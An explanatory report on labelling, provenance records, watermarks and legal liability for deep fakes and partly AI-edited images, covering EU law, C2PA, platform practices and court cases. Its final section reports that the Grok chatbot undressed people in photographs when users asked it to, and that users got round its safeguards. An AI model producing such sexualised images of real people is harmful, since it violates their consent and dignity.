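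The Commission tested icon designs on people in several member states. Icons with a word such as "modified" did significantly better for noticeability and clarity than icons without one, which is a good reason to include the word. The results described in the Code don't show whether viewers then believed the true parts of an edited picture and rejected the false ones.

The duty to label deep fakes began on 2 August 2026. Providers had to start marking the output of new AI systems on the same day, but had until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that break the rules risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies.

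### Labels on the platforms

In spring 2024 Meta began adding the label "Made with AI" to pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads if it detected standard signals of AI use, however much AI had changed them. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, for example by using an AI tool to remove a speck. The signal showed that someone had used such a tool, but viewers could easily take the label to mean that AI had made the whole picture.

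In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on content that AI had generated. This solved the photographers' problem by treating every edit as less important than generation. The label could then be hidden on a picture like the tearful arrest photograph but visible on an invented sunset. The EU's test is better for viewers because it can exempt the removal of a speck and still cover an altered face.

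Instagram's rules still differ from the EU's approach. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in August 2026 that Instagram requires users to label digitally generated or altered video and audio that is realistic, but not still images. It can label images automatically when it detects standard AI signals or the use of Meta's own tools. In their sample of posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, and the rest appeared only in the post's description. X, where the White House posted the arrest photograph, was the only one of the four platforms they studied that didn't require users to label AI content.

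They also examined how often platforms label deep fakes in practice. Three of them reviewed 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They found 43 deep fakes among the 400 posts that came from searches for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. If the implied truth effect also applies to AI labels, the other 29 may have seemed more believable because viewers expected fakes to be labelled. The sample is too small to give a rate for whole platforms, and the reviewers may have missed the most convincing fakes.

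Platforms report removing synthetic media far more often than labelling it. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined about 153 million moderation decisions on synthetic media that platforms had reported to an EU database by April 2026. About 130 million were removals and about 1.4 million were labels. Platforms may have removed many of these posts for reasons unrelated to AI, and they may not report every label to the database.

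A platform can automatically check for a signal that somebody used AI, but deciding whether an edit changed the meaning usually takes judgement. Even with detailed written instructions, Rijsbosch and colleagues found the line highly subjective for partly AI-made content and for videos with several segments. Mistakes are likely, so photographers need a way to challenge wrong labels. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its detection system added, but not those based on more reliable signals.

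## Recording the history of an edited file

A label such as "AI changed this person's expression" requires a record of the change. With provenance records, each tool that creates or edits a file attaches a signed account of what it did. A complete set of records would list every file that went into a picture, so nobody would need to test a model to find out whether the picture depended on a particular photograph. In practice, the records are often lost before a picture reaches its viewers, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the scene was real.

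### What a record contains

The main open standard for recording a file's history comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body. C2PA calls each record a manifest or, for the public, a Content Credential. According to its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4 of the standard, a manifest contains statements called assertions. One assertion lists actions such as "created", "opened" and "edited", and others may give the time or the camera model. The tool that makes the manifest combines references to these assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

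An ordinary manifest must also contain exactly one hard binding, which ties it to the content through a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and changing even one pixel produces a different string. To check a picture, software calculates

h′ = SHA-256(the file without its manifest)

and compares h′ with the value h in the manifest. If they match and the signature is valid, neither the picture nor the statements have changed since the tool signed them. The calculation has to skip the manifest because the manifest contains h.

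The first action must be "created" or "opened". "Created" covers both a new photograph and a picture that a model generates from a text prompt. "Opened" means that the tool started from an existing file, which the manifest lists as an ingredient. C2PA's guidance for developers lists three relations between an ingredient and the new file. A parent is the earlier version that the tool opened, a component is one of several pieces that the tool combined, and an input is something the user gave to a generative model, such as a prompt or reference picture. An ingredient can have its own manifest, so the history can branch.

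An action can also carry a source type from a list maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The table lists the main source types, with examples inferred from their definitions.

| Source type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A camera or recorder captured a real-life source | An untouched photograph |
| Multi-frame computational capture | Software automatically merged several frames of a real-life source | Probably a group portrait from Google's Best Take |
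| Human edits | A person made the changes | A manual crop |
| Trained algorithmic media | A model made everything, without existing media as a main input | The invented woman in case 6 |
| Composite with trained algorithmic media | AI output combined with other media | The undressed photograph in case 2 |
| Composite including generative AI elements | A mixture in which at least one element is AI-generated | A collage with one generated picture |

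The term for composites of AI output and other media is the newer of the two. IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* explains that the older term wasn't specific enough for pictures made with inpainting, or with outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its edges.

Case 3 fits these source types poorly, as it does the EU's icons. The ingredient list can cover it, because the tool can name the woman's photograph as an input. Case 4 has no input photograph, so the tool would record a newly created, fully AI-generated picture. C2PA makes naming the model optional, and someone who had secretly fine-tuned it on the woman's pictures would have good reason to leave the name out.

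Software that reads only the source type can also mistake an edited file for a fully generated one. In one of C2PA's sample records, a tool opens an existing picture and enhances it with AI, and the record gives the enhancement the source type for fully generated media. A platform would also have to check for the "opened" action to avoid the mistake that photographers complained about when Meta labelled their retouched pictures "Made with AI".

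### One photograph through six steps

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a woman outside a courthouse. An editor crops it and uses an AI tool to replace a rubbish bin with paving. Someone else uses a second tool to replace the woman's face with another woman's, takes a screenshot of the result and uploads it to a social network. The table shows what a fully compliant tool could record at each step, where h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the four versions.

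| Step | First action | What the manifest adds | State of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera photograph | Created | Digital capture, time, camera, h₁ | Begins |
| Crop | Opened, with the photograph as parent | "Cropped", h₂ | Intact |
| AI fill | Opened, with the cropped version as parent | "Edited", composite with AI media, a rectangle marking the paving, h₃ | Intact |
| Face replacement | Opened, with the filled version as parent | "Edited", composite with AI media, an outline of the face, the other woman's photograph as a component, h₄ | Intact only if the second tool supports the standard |
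| Screenshot | None | Nothing | Broken |
| Upload | None | Nothing about the earlier steps | Broken |

The rectangle and outline use regions of interest, a feature of C2PA's specification that lets a tool attach an action to a rectangle, circle or polygon in a picture, or to a stretch of time in a recording. A record can therefore distinguish new paving from a new face, which the "AI modified" icon and the share of changed pixels cannot do.

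Each link also relies on the tool that made it. A manifest doesn't usually include the earlier file, so a later reader can't recalculate h₁ from the cropped version. According to C2PA's explainer, the cropping tool checks the photograph when opening it and records the result. Readers have to trust that result.

The chain is most likely to break at the face replacement, because people who make deceptive pictures can easily choose a tool that doesn't support the C2PA standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) counts 54 products from 31 companies that had passed its conformance programme by 14 May 2026, though a product can support the standard without passing. A tool that doesn't support it may delete the manifests, which leaves no history, or copy them unchanged into the new file. If it copies them, the new picture no longer matches h₃, which shows that something changed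 after the AI fill but not what changed.

The chain can also resume after a gap. If a newspaper opens the altered picture in a compliant program and publishes it, the program signs a new manifest. According to C2PA's explainer, if somebody crops a picture without recording the change, the next signer "implicitly attests" to the crop. That is reasonable for a crop, which an editor can often judge by looking at the picture. With a well-made face replacement, the newspaper would be vouching for a change it had never noticed. If the failed manifest is still attached, the program should record the failure, but if the face-swapping tool deleted the manifest, the editor has no warning.

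Even a complete record of the earlier edits would be lost in the screenshot, which saves what is on the screen as a new file. Without the screenshot, many social networks would still have broken the link between the picture and its record by resizing the picture or removing its metadata. A viewer who checks the upload will find no Content Credentials, just as with a genuine photograph from an older camera.

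### What a valid signature proves

C2PA's deployment guide distinguishes "valid" from "trusted". A valid manifest is intact and matches its file, but anybody might have signed it. A trusted manifest also has a signer on C2PA's trust list. The signer is normally the maker of the camera or software, not the person who used it, and the core standard doesn't require that person's name. A trusted signature on the cropped photograph therefore shows that a recognised product recorded the edit to this file as "cropped".

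A signed edit history doesn't establish that the scene was real. A camera can accurately record that it took a photograph even if the subject was a printed fake. The history also doesn't establish consent. A compliant tool could give the undressed photograph in case 2 a complete and truthful history, including a link to the clothed original. This would help the woman prove that the picture was fake, but the signature would be valid whether or not she had agreed to the edit.

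In 2025 a Nikon Z6 III signed pictures it hadn't taken, after Nikon added C2PA records to the model in a software update. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack, who owned two of the cameras, enabled the records on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved its memory card to the signing camera. In that camera's multiple exposure mode, which overlays a new shot on a stored one, he chose his unsigned photograph as the stored shot, and the camera signed the result.

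The picture in the first test began as a photograph, but in a second test Horshack generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and used the same mode to have the camera sign it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that this was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen. The signature was cryptographically sound in both tests, but the camera's statement about where the picture came from was false.

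Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates but left existing ones in place. A certificate links a signing key to its owner, and verification software is supposed to reject revoked ones. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. But revocation works only if the verification software checks for it. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Horshack showed that other verification sites still accepted the forgeries.

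The weakness wasn't confined to Nikon. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that software which met C2PA's requirements accepted manifests signed with certificates known to be compromised. Different checking programs gave inconsistent results for the same kind of record. Attackers could alter timestamps and make undetected changes to the part of a file that the hash skips. C2PA presents its conformance programme as an independent sign that a product works correctly, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it certified products without technical review. They studied version 2.2 of the standard and an early version of the programme. C2PA adopted some of their proposed fixes in version 2.3, so some of these faults may no longer exist.

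### Finding a lost record

C2PA uses a soft binding to recover a picture's manifest when a screenshot or upload has removed it. The binding connects the picture to a copy of the manifest in an online repository. It can be an invisible watermark, which is a faint signal in the pixels that carries an identifier. It can also be a fingerprint, which is a short code that software calculates from the picture and looks up in a database. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint should stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the picture.

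Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered copies of images. At least one method worked for 69% of the copies, so the history of nearly a third could not have been recovered. Adding a watermark also changed the results of one standard fingerprinting method so much that 62% of images no longer matched their original fingerprint. A service should therefore calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

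A false match is worse than a missing record because it attaches someone else's history to the picture. If a database holds M pictures and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, the expected number of false matches per search is M × p. The best fingerprints in the benchmark found 75.5% of altered images when p was one in ten million. Even at that rate, a search of ten million pictures would produce about one false match on average. All versions of TrustMark, a well-known watermarking system, also wrongly detected a mark in between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend testing for the specific identifier that the service expects.

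For a partly edited picture, even a correct match can mislead. Suppose the AI fill tool in the courthouse example had added a watermark and stored its manifest online. If the watermark survived the face replacement and the screenshot, a search would return the history of the picture as it was before the face was replaced. C2PA suggests comparing the picture's fingerprint with one stored in the manifest, but a fingerprint designed to match despite small changes may still match when a small face in a wide shot has been replaced. An automatic badge reading "verified photograph" would then hide the face replacement, the one edit that mattered, though a person who compared the upload with a stored thumbnail would quickly see that the woman was different.

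### Watermarks after a partial edit

A simple watermark shows why small edits are difficult to mark. The software makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, by an amount s, in a secret pattern. The detector checks how well the picture follows the pattern and compares the total with the pixels' natural variation, σ. If the picture has N pixels and a fraction f of them carry the mark, the expected score is

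Z = f · (s/σ) · √N

If a picture has one million pixels, s is a hundredth of σ, and every pixel carries the mark, the score is 10. A threshold of about 4.75 would wrongly flag roughly one unmarked picture in a million.

Suppose an editor pastes a marked, AI-generated placard of 40,000 pixels into an unmarked photograph of this size. Only 4% of the pixels carry the mark, so the score falls to 0.4. Even if the detector examined the placard alone, the score would be only 2, because a small area contains too little signal. If the editor instead pastes an unmarked placard into a marked photograph, 96% of the marked pixels remain and the score is 9.6. The detector then reports the picture as marked but does not show that the placard was added.

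Current watermarks use neural networks and don't follow this formula exactly, but they also have fewer pixels to use in a small area. Some are designed for this problem, including the Watermark Anything Model, which is described in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026). It estimates whether each pixel is marked, and so can show which region carries the watermark. This would identify the pasted placard without labelling the whole photograph as AI-generated, if the generator had marked the placard strongly enough.

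Other systems mark the entire photograph so that later edits leave a visible gap. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) explains that many of them embed a durable mark to identify the owner and a fragile one that edits damage. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) compared one established such system, EditGuard, with its own method, PAI. In the table, the overlap is the area shared by the real and detected edits, divided by the total area the two cover together.

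| Type of edit | EditGuard: owner's mark read | PAI: owner's mark read | EditGuard: overlap | PAI: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local edits | 99.00% | 100% | 78% | 58% |
| Face swaps | 99.15% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Regeneration of the whole picture | 0.08% | 100% | 22% | 67% |

EditGuard worked well as long as most of the original pixels remained, but regeneration erased almost all of its owner's mark. Of two edits that look the same to the user, one can therefore preserve the mark while the other destroys it, depending on whether the software splices the new region into the original. PAI's mark survived every type of edit in the test, but PAI located local edits less precisely than EditGuard and detected attacks with only 73% to 85% accuracy.

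Both systems could still read the owner's mark in at least 99% of face-swapped pictures. A durable mark is therefore good evidence of where the rest of a photograph came from, but it doesn't show whether the face is genuine.

The small background changes that come with regeneration also make edits harder to locate. A system that reports every changed pixel would mark nearly all of a regenerated picture as altered, when the viewer needs to know about the face. *ReliaGuard* (2026) therefore tests regenerated and spliced edits separately.

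Deletions are even harder to detect. If somebody cuts "never" from the mayor's denial, "I never took any money from developers", every remaining sound is original and may still carry its watermark. The watermark would reveal the cut only if it also encoded the order of the sounds.

### What EU law requires

Providers of generative AI systems in the EU must mark their output, but the mark has to show only that AI generated or manipulated the content. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers need not record or keep a full provenance chain, though they may use one to comply. The marking requirement also covers material that mixes human and AI work.

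In the courthouse example, the provider of the face-replacement tool would have to mark its output. The original photograph and an ordinary crop need no mark, and the AI fill used to remove the bin may be exempt if the removal doesn't change what the picture means. A fully compliant picture could therefore carry only a mark showing that AI had manipulated it, without identifying the original photograph or the altered region. The guidelines encourage platforms to preserve such marks, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

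### Reconstructing a history without records

When no record survives, researchers can try to work out a picture's ancestry from the versions in circulation. They call this image phylogeny, after the study of evolutionary descent. The result is a provenance graph, with an arrow from each picture to any version made directly from it.

*Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) describes how to trace an image's history in a database of ten million images. Comparing every pair would take about 50 trillion comparisons, so the software first selects images that may be related to the one in question. It then decides which of these are directly linked, and finally which image in each linked pair came first. For example, a crop usually comes after the fuller version, because cropping removes part of the scene. AI outpainting weakens that clue, since the larger image may be the later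 one.

*Image Provenance Analysis via Graph Encoding with Vision Transformer* (2024) improved on earlier methods by comparing small patches of images and using the structure of the whole graph to determine the direction of each change. But being better than earlier methods doesn't make a graph safe to rely on when blaming somebody. One common way to score the arrows is

edge overlap = 2C / (T + R)

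where T is the number of true arrows, R the number in the reconstruction and C the number that appear in both. The courthouse example has three true arrows, from the camera photograph to the crop, from the crop to the AI fill, and from the AI fill to the face replacement. Suppose the software finds the first two but draws the last arrow from the crop to the face replacement. The score is 4/6, or 0.67, and the graph wrongly implies that whoever replaced the face also removed the bin.

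A reconstruction also can't include a version that isn't in the database, such as a private photograph on the woman's phone. Reconstruction should work best on partial edits, which keep recognisable pieces of their source. A new picture generated from her photograph may have no patches that match it, and a picture from a model that can already generate her face has no parent image. A missing arrow in the reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that no real photograph was involved.

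### What records can reveal about photographers and sources

A complete history can endanger the person who took the picture or the people in it. A manifest may contain the time, the camera's details and thumbnails of earlier versions. If a journalist crops a confidential source out of a photograph, the source's face could still be visible in the thumbnail of the original. Photographers who leave out their names may also be traceable if each camera has its own certificate, because the signatures would link all the pictures from that camera.

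The standard allows later tools to remove much of this material. C2PA gives the example of a human rights worker who films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation, which removes the details that identify the worker. The footage can still serve as evidence in court. The new manifest must note what type of information is missing. Tools may not remove the list of actions or the hashes, since readers need them to follow the history and check the file. This is a sensible compromise, but it protects the worker only if the organisation finds every revealing detail.

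Fingerprints can leak information too. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed recognisable images from the codes of three widely known systems. If a manifest includes such a code, removing the thumbnail may not hide the original. Online repositories create another risk, because a stranger who finds a stripped copy could use it to retrieve the full record. C2PA recommends letting creators remove entries and choose which manifests the public can search.

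Photographers can avoid all these risks by attaching no record, but viewers may then trust them less. Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that the absence of C2PA data can itself count against a picture. C2PA gives inconsistent advice about this. In its explainer, it says people should assume nothing about a picture's trustworthiness purely because it lacks a record, but in its deployment guide, it advises treating such content "cautiously". The deployment guide's advice would disadvantage people with good reasons for anonymity and everyone who owns an older camera.

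The EU's marking rules avoid much of this problem because, under the guidelines, providers should not process information about a creator's identity for marking. In the courthouse example, this would keep the photographer anonymous, but also the person who replaced the woman's face.

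## Dividing responsibility among users, tool makers, platforms and data suppliers

Even a complete provenance record would show only which files and tools went into a picture, not who should answer for the harm, because many people may have contributed and most of them may have done nothing wrong. If someone uses an AI tool to make a fake nude from a woman's photograph and the image spreads, she might blame the person who requested the image, the company that built the tool, the person who posted the image, the platform that carried it, or whoever supplied the model's training images.

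### Four grounds of responsibility

She could have four kinds of reason to blame someone. They may have caused the harm, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. They may have controlled the step that made the picture harmful, which in case 2 is the undressing. They may have foreseen the harm, or had good reason to. Or they may have profited from it.

A person can meet one of these conditions without the others. The photographer who took the clothed portrait is a cause of the undressed version, but didn't control the undressing, had no reason to expect it and earned nothing from it. An engineer who warned her employer that its tool would undress people foresaw the harm but may have had no power to prevent it. An investor may profit from the tool without knowing what people do with it.

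Tracing a picture to its sources can identify only causes, and it tends to lead to people who aren't responsible for the harm. The recognisable parts of the undressed picture depend on the woman's face and the photographer's work, so tracing them leads to the woman, who is the victim, and the photographer, who is a bystander. The picture doesn't show whether the tool maker had ignored complaints or charged for the edit.

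Control and foresight together are the best test of fault, because it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither prevent nor expect. Causation then limits which losses a person at fault has to pay for. Profit is a reason to make someone give up their earnings, even if others were more to blame. Product liability law often makes even a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, partly because the manufacturer can spread the cost over its customers. That reasoning applies better to a company that sells subscriptions than to a student who gives a model away.

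Blame doesn't have to add up to 100%. The man who asks for the picture can be fully to blame, and so can a company that advertised a tool for making it. But the woman should recover her loss only once, so somebody has to decide how much of the compensation each of them pays.

### The undressed photograph and the fine-tuned model

Suppose that in each case one man uses an AI tool to make a sexual picture of a woman, another man posts it, and a social network hosts it. In case 2, the first man uploads a clothed photograph of her to a commercial tool. In case 4, he downloads an open model that a stranger has fine-tuned on five pictures of her and shared on a model-sharing site, then types a prompt without uploading anything. The table applies the four grounds to each participant.

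| Participant | Case 2: he uploads her photograph | Case 4: he uses a model fine-tuned on her |
|---|---|---|
| Person who asks | Heavy responsibility, since he chooses to undress a woman he knows is real | The same if he knows the model depicts a real woman, less if he had no reason to suspect it |
| Tool maker | Responsible if it could have foreseen and blocked the request | Less control, because its base model runs on other people's computers |
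| Fine-tuner | Not involved | Heavy responsibility if they intended sexual use or could easily have expected it |
| Host of the model | Not involved | Responsible if the listing makes the purpose plain, or if it ignores a complaint |
| Poster | Responsible for exposing her | The same |
| Platform | Responsible once it knows, or earlier if it supplied the tool | The same |

The person who posts an image and the platform that hosts it deal only with the finished picture, so whether it was made from a photograph makes no difference to them. It matters more for the user who requests the image. A user who uploaded a woman's portrait can hardly deny that he had her in mind, but one who downloaded a model labelled with a made-up name may honestly believe that the woman it depicts is invented.

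In case 4 the fine-tuner supplies the woman's likeness, and any number of strangers can then use it. That is a good reason to treat publishing a sexual model of her as a wrong in itself, even before anyone uses it. The host can't easily claim to be surprised by such a model, since Hawkins found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people on two repositories. If the woman is famous, a general model may be able to reproduce her face without any fine-tuning. The company that trained the model is then responsible for supplying her likeness, and it could at least block her name in its own service.

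### Altered and forged cheques

American law has long divided losses from cheque fraud according to whether a thief altered a genuine cheque or forged a whole one. The depositary bank, where the cheque is deposited, typically bears the loss if the thief changed the payee's name or the amount on a genuine cheque, whereas the paying bank, which holds the account the cheque is drawn on, typically bears it if the thief forged the account holder's signature.

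The Federal Reserve Board's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2018) traces the rule on forgeries to the English case *Price v. Neal* (1762) and bases its explanation of how responsibility is divided on what each bank can detect. The paying bank is best placed to know its customer's signature. The depositary bank can inspect the cheque when it is deposited and tell whether the amount is unusual for the depositor.

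Copying technology undermined this division. Judge Posner's opinion in *Wachovia Bank, N.A. v. Foster Bancshares, Inc.* (2006) concerned a cheque for $133,026 that MediaEdge had written to CMP Media. A woman named Choi deposited a cheque for that amount at Foster Bank with her own name as payee, withdrew the money and vanished. Wachovia, the paying bank, had routinely destroyed the paper cheque and kept only an image, so nobody could tell whether Choi had changed the name on the original or printed an otherwise identical copy with her name on it.

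Posner ruled for Wachovia. Changing the payee's name is the classic alteration, so Foster had to do more than point out that a forgery was possible. Posner also asked which bank could have avoided the loss more cheaply. Foster might have delayed the withdrawal, since the deposit was large and there was no evidence that Choi had made similar ones. In the same year, another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about a cheque that nobody could classify as altered or forged.

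The Federal Reserve settled the matter for electronic cheques with a rule that took effect on 1 January 2019. In a dispute between banks, the law now presumes that someone altered the cheque unless the evidence makes another explanation more likely. The presumption ends if the original becomes available to all the banks involved. It doesn't apply if the paper original passed between the two banks, which addresses the concern that paying banks would gain by destroying evidence. Wachovia received the paper cheque from Foster, so it could not rely on the presumption today.

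A bank may not properly charge its customer for either kind of cheque, so the distinction affects only which bank pays. A law on sexual fakes could likewise protect the woman regardless of how the picture was made, and leave any dispute about the method to the companies.

The other idea is to let a court presume whichever version of events is worse for the company that ran the tool, if the company kept no record of uploads. A woman shown in a fake rarely knows whether anyone uploaded her photograph, but the company could have recorded it. Posner doubted that banks should have to store "mountains of paper checks", and storing every uploaded photograph would create privacy risks. A company could instead keep a hash of the upload and a note that it showed a person.

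The analogy with a bank inspecting a cheque fails in one respect that counts against AI companies, because a stranger made the cheque, whereas the AI company's own tool makes the picture.

### Many people who each add a little

*Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned a loss that thousands of people helped to cause, whereas cheque law mostly moves a whole loss from one bank to another. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing child abuse images, two of which showed a victim known in court as Amy. She put her losses from the continuing trade in her images at nearly $3.4 million, mostly lost income. So many other people had the images that she would have lost as much without Paroline, and under the ordinary test of causation every possessor could use that excuse.

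The Supreme Court rejected that excuse, but it also rejected Amy's argument that Paroline owed the full amount. It told trial judges to set restitution by the defendant's relative role in causing the victim's losses. Judges should consider:

- how many past offenders contributed to the losses, and how many more the courts are likely to convict
- any reliable estimate of the total number of offenders, including those the police will never catch
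- how many images of the victim the defendant had, and whether he copied or shared them
- whether he had any connection with making them.

The Court said the award should be neither crushing nor merely symbolic, but gave no formula. The dissenting justices thought this compromise had no basis in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts would have awarded Amy nothing under the law as written, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have awarded the full sum. In 2018 Congress kept the relative-role test but set a minimum of $3,000 per victim for offences that include possession. At that minimum, more than 1,100 defendants would have to pay before Amy recovered her losses.

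Very few people whose images are in a model's training data could claim under the statute. It applies only after a conviction for a federal child exploitation crime, so a woman whose holiday snapshots trained an image generator has no claim. A victim might have one if photographs of her abuse were in the dataset and a court convicted somebody of knowingly copying them. She would not need to prove that her photograph affected any output, because the copying itself harms her.

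The method would not work well as a model for paying everyone whose pictures contributed, either. In *Paroline* many people had wronged one victim, who had a large loss, whereas with training data one company has used pictures of a great many people, most of whom have lost nothing measurable through any particular output. If a court awarded €10,000 over one picture and split it equally among 100 million people in the training set, each would receive a hundredth of a cent. Training-data attribution is too unreliable to justify unequal shares. A claim or licence fee for the training as a whole would make more sense.

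*Paroline* fits the users of a fine-tuned model much better. If 500 strangers download a model of one woman and generate sexual pictures of her, she may be unable to tell which of them caused her to lose a job. A court could still ask how many people used the model, how many pictures each made and whether they shared them. The fine-tuner would owe the largest share, like an offender who helped make the original images.

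### Providers, deployers and stripped marks

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers, which offer AI systems under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. Under the European Commission's guidelines on labelling, a company that retrains another firm's system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, but the original provider remains responsible for the old one. A business that hires an advertising agency without controlling how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and a platform that only carries other people's content is not one either.

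These categories suit companies better than the people in case 4. The marking duties apply to AI systems, and a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model file may not be offering a complete system. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that an early draft of the EU's Code of Practice would have imposed hard obligations on signatories that supply models separately, but the final version leaves their participation voluntary.

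Slaughter and May also identifies a gap in liability when somebody removes the marks from a deep fake and spreads it unlabelled. Companies that sign the Code must make their marks robust against screenshots and deliberate removal, and must forbid removal in their terms of use, but signing doesn't make them responsible for what third parties do. The law firm says it is unclear whether the provider, the platform or someone else would be liable under the AI Act, and in what shares.

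Control and foresight suggest that the person who strips the mark is the most at fault, since people usually strip a mark to hide the picture's origin. The provider should be held responsible only if its mark was weaker than the available technology allowed, because no current mark survives everything. A platform that routinely deletes marks from every upload has complete control over that step and can foresee the result. Yet the AI Act does not require platforms to preserve marks. Only the voluntary Code and the European Commission's non-binding guidelines encourage them to, although a platform could preserve the marks on millions of files with a single change.

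### The ban on nudification tools

The EU has banned some AI tools in addition to requiring labelling. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

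A provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended for such material. It also breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

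These conditions rest on foresight and control. The wording "generate or manipulate" makes cases 2, 3 and 4 equivalent. Brightening a nude photograph is exempt because it doesn't expose more of the body. A nude of an invented adult is outside the ban, and one that resembles a real woman by chance probably is too. A company can foresee that some invented faces will resemble real women, but it can't reproduce the resemblance to a particular woman on request, and the ban on use doesn't cover accidents.

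Case 4 depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. If fine-tuning counts, the maker of a base model that can't draw the woman would escape responsibility, and the question would shift to whoever fine-tuned it. But if anyone can fine-tune the model with five photographs and free software, a regulator might consider the modification minor. The European Commission may clarify this in guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

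The definition of a deployer leaves another gap. A man who digitally undresses a colleague in a photograph for his own gratification may not count as a deployer, because his use is personal. National criminal law would have to cover his conduct, as it now does in England and Wales.

The EU's ban on AI nudification has had little visible effect in its first days. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi accepts that the harms are real but calls the ban rushed, and objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

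Much of the activity also takes place on websites other than the tools themselves. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women and four men whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or portrait.

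A gateway site makes no pictures and may host only a genuine portrait, so a test of traceability would not flag it. But its operator chooses the target, foresees the use and probably earns money from the link. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such sites and the misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They would also require app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. That seems sensible, because a payment firm can cut off an offshore site that European regulators can't reach, but it should have to act only on clear evidence.

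### Legal actions over Grok

The largest test of tool makers' liability concerns xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. In late 2025 and early 2026, its chatbot Grok edited photographs to undress the people in them when users of the social network X asked it to. The table lists legal actions that followed.

| Action | Main allegation | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's lawsuit | Misleading safety claims, undisclosed defects, and offering Grok without adequate safeguards | Filed 23 November 2026, unresolved on 2 December |
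| Virginia's lawsuit | Misleading safety claims and concealed risks | Filed 23 November, unresolved on 2 December |
| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's lawsuit | Grok made and posted sexualised versions of her photograph | Filed 18 November, allegations unproven |
| Anonymous women's lawsuit in California | Grok made sexual deepfakes of them | A federal judge let them sue under pseudonyms |
| Proposed class action in California | xAI trained Grok on its own abusive outputs | Filed, allegations unproven |
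| EU investigation under the Digital Services Act | X failed to deal with the risks from Grok | No decision by 3 December |
| California attorney general's investigation | Violations similar to those the two states allege | Announced in January 2026 |

Oregon and Virginia are suing under consumer protection law. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that both cases depend on what the companies told the public about Grok's safeguards. The courts may therefore never need to decide whether a picture was edited or newly created. Penalties can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The drawback is that this kind of law protects consumers, and a woman in one of the pictures may never have used X or Grok.

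*Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson blamed people who deliberately broke the terms of service and worked to get round the safeguards. The company has also acted on that view by suing a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported in July.

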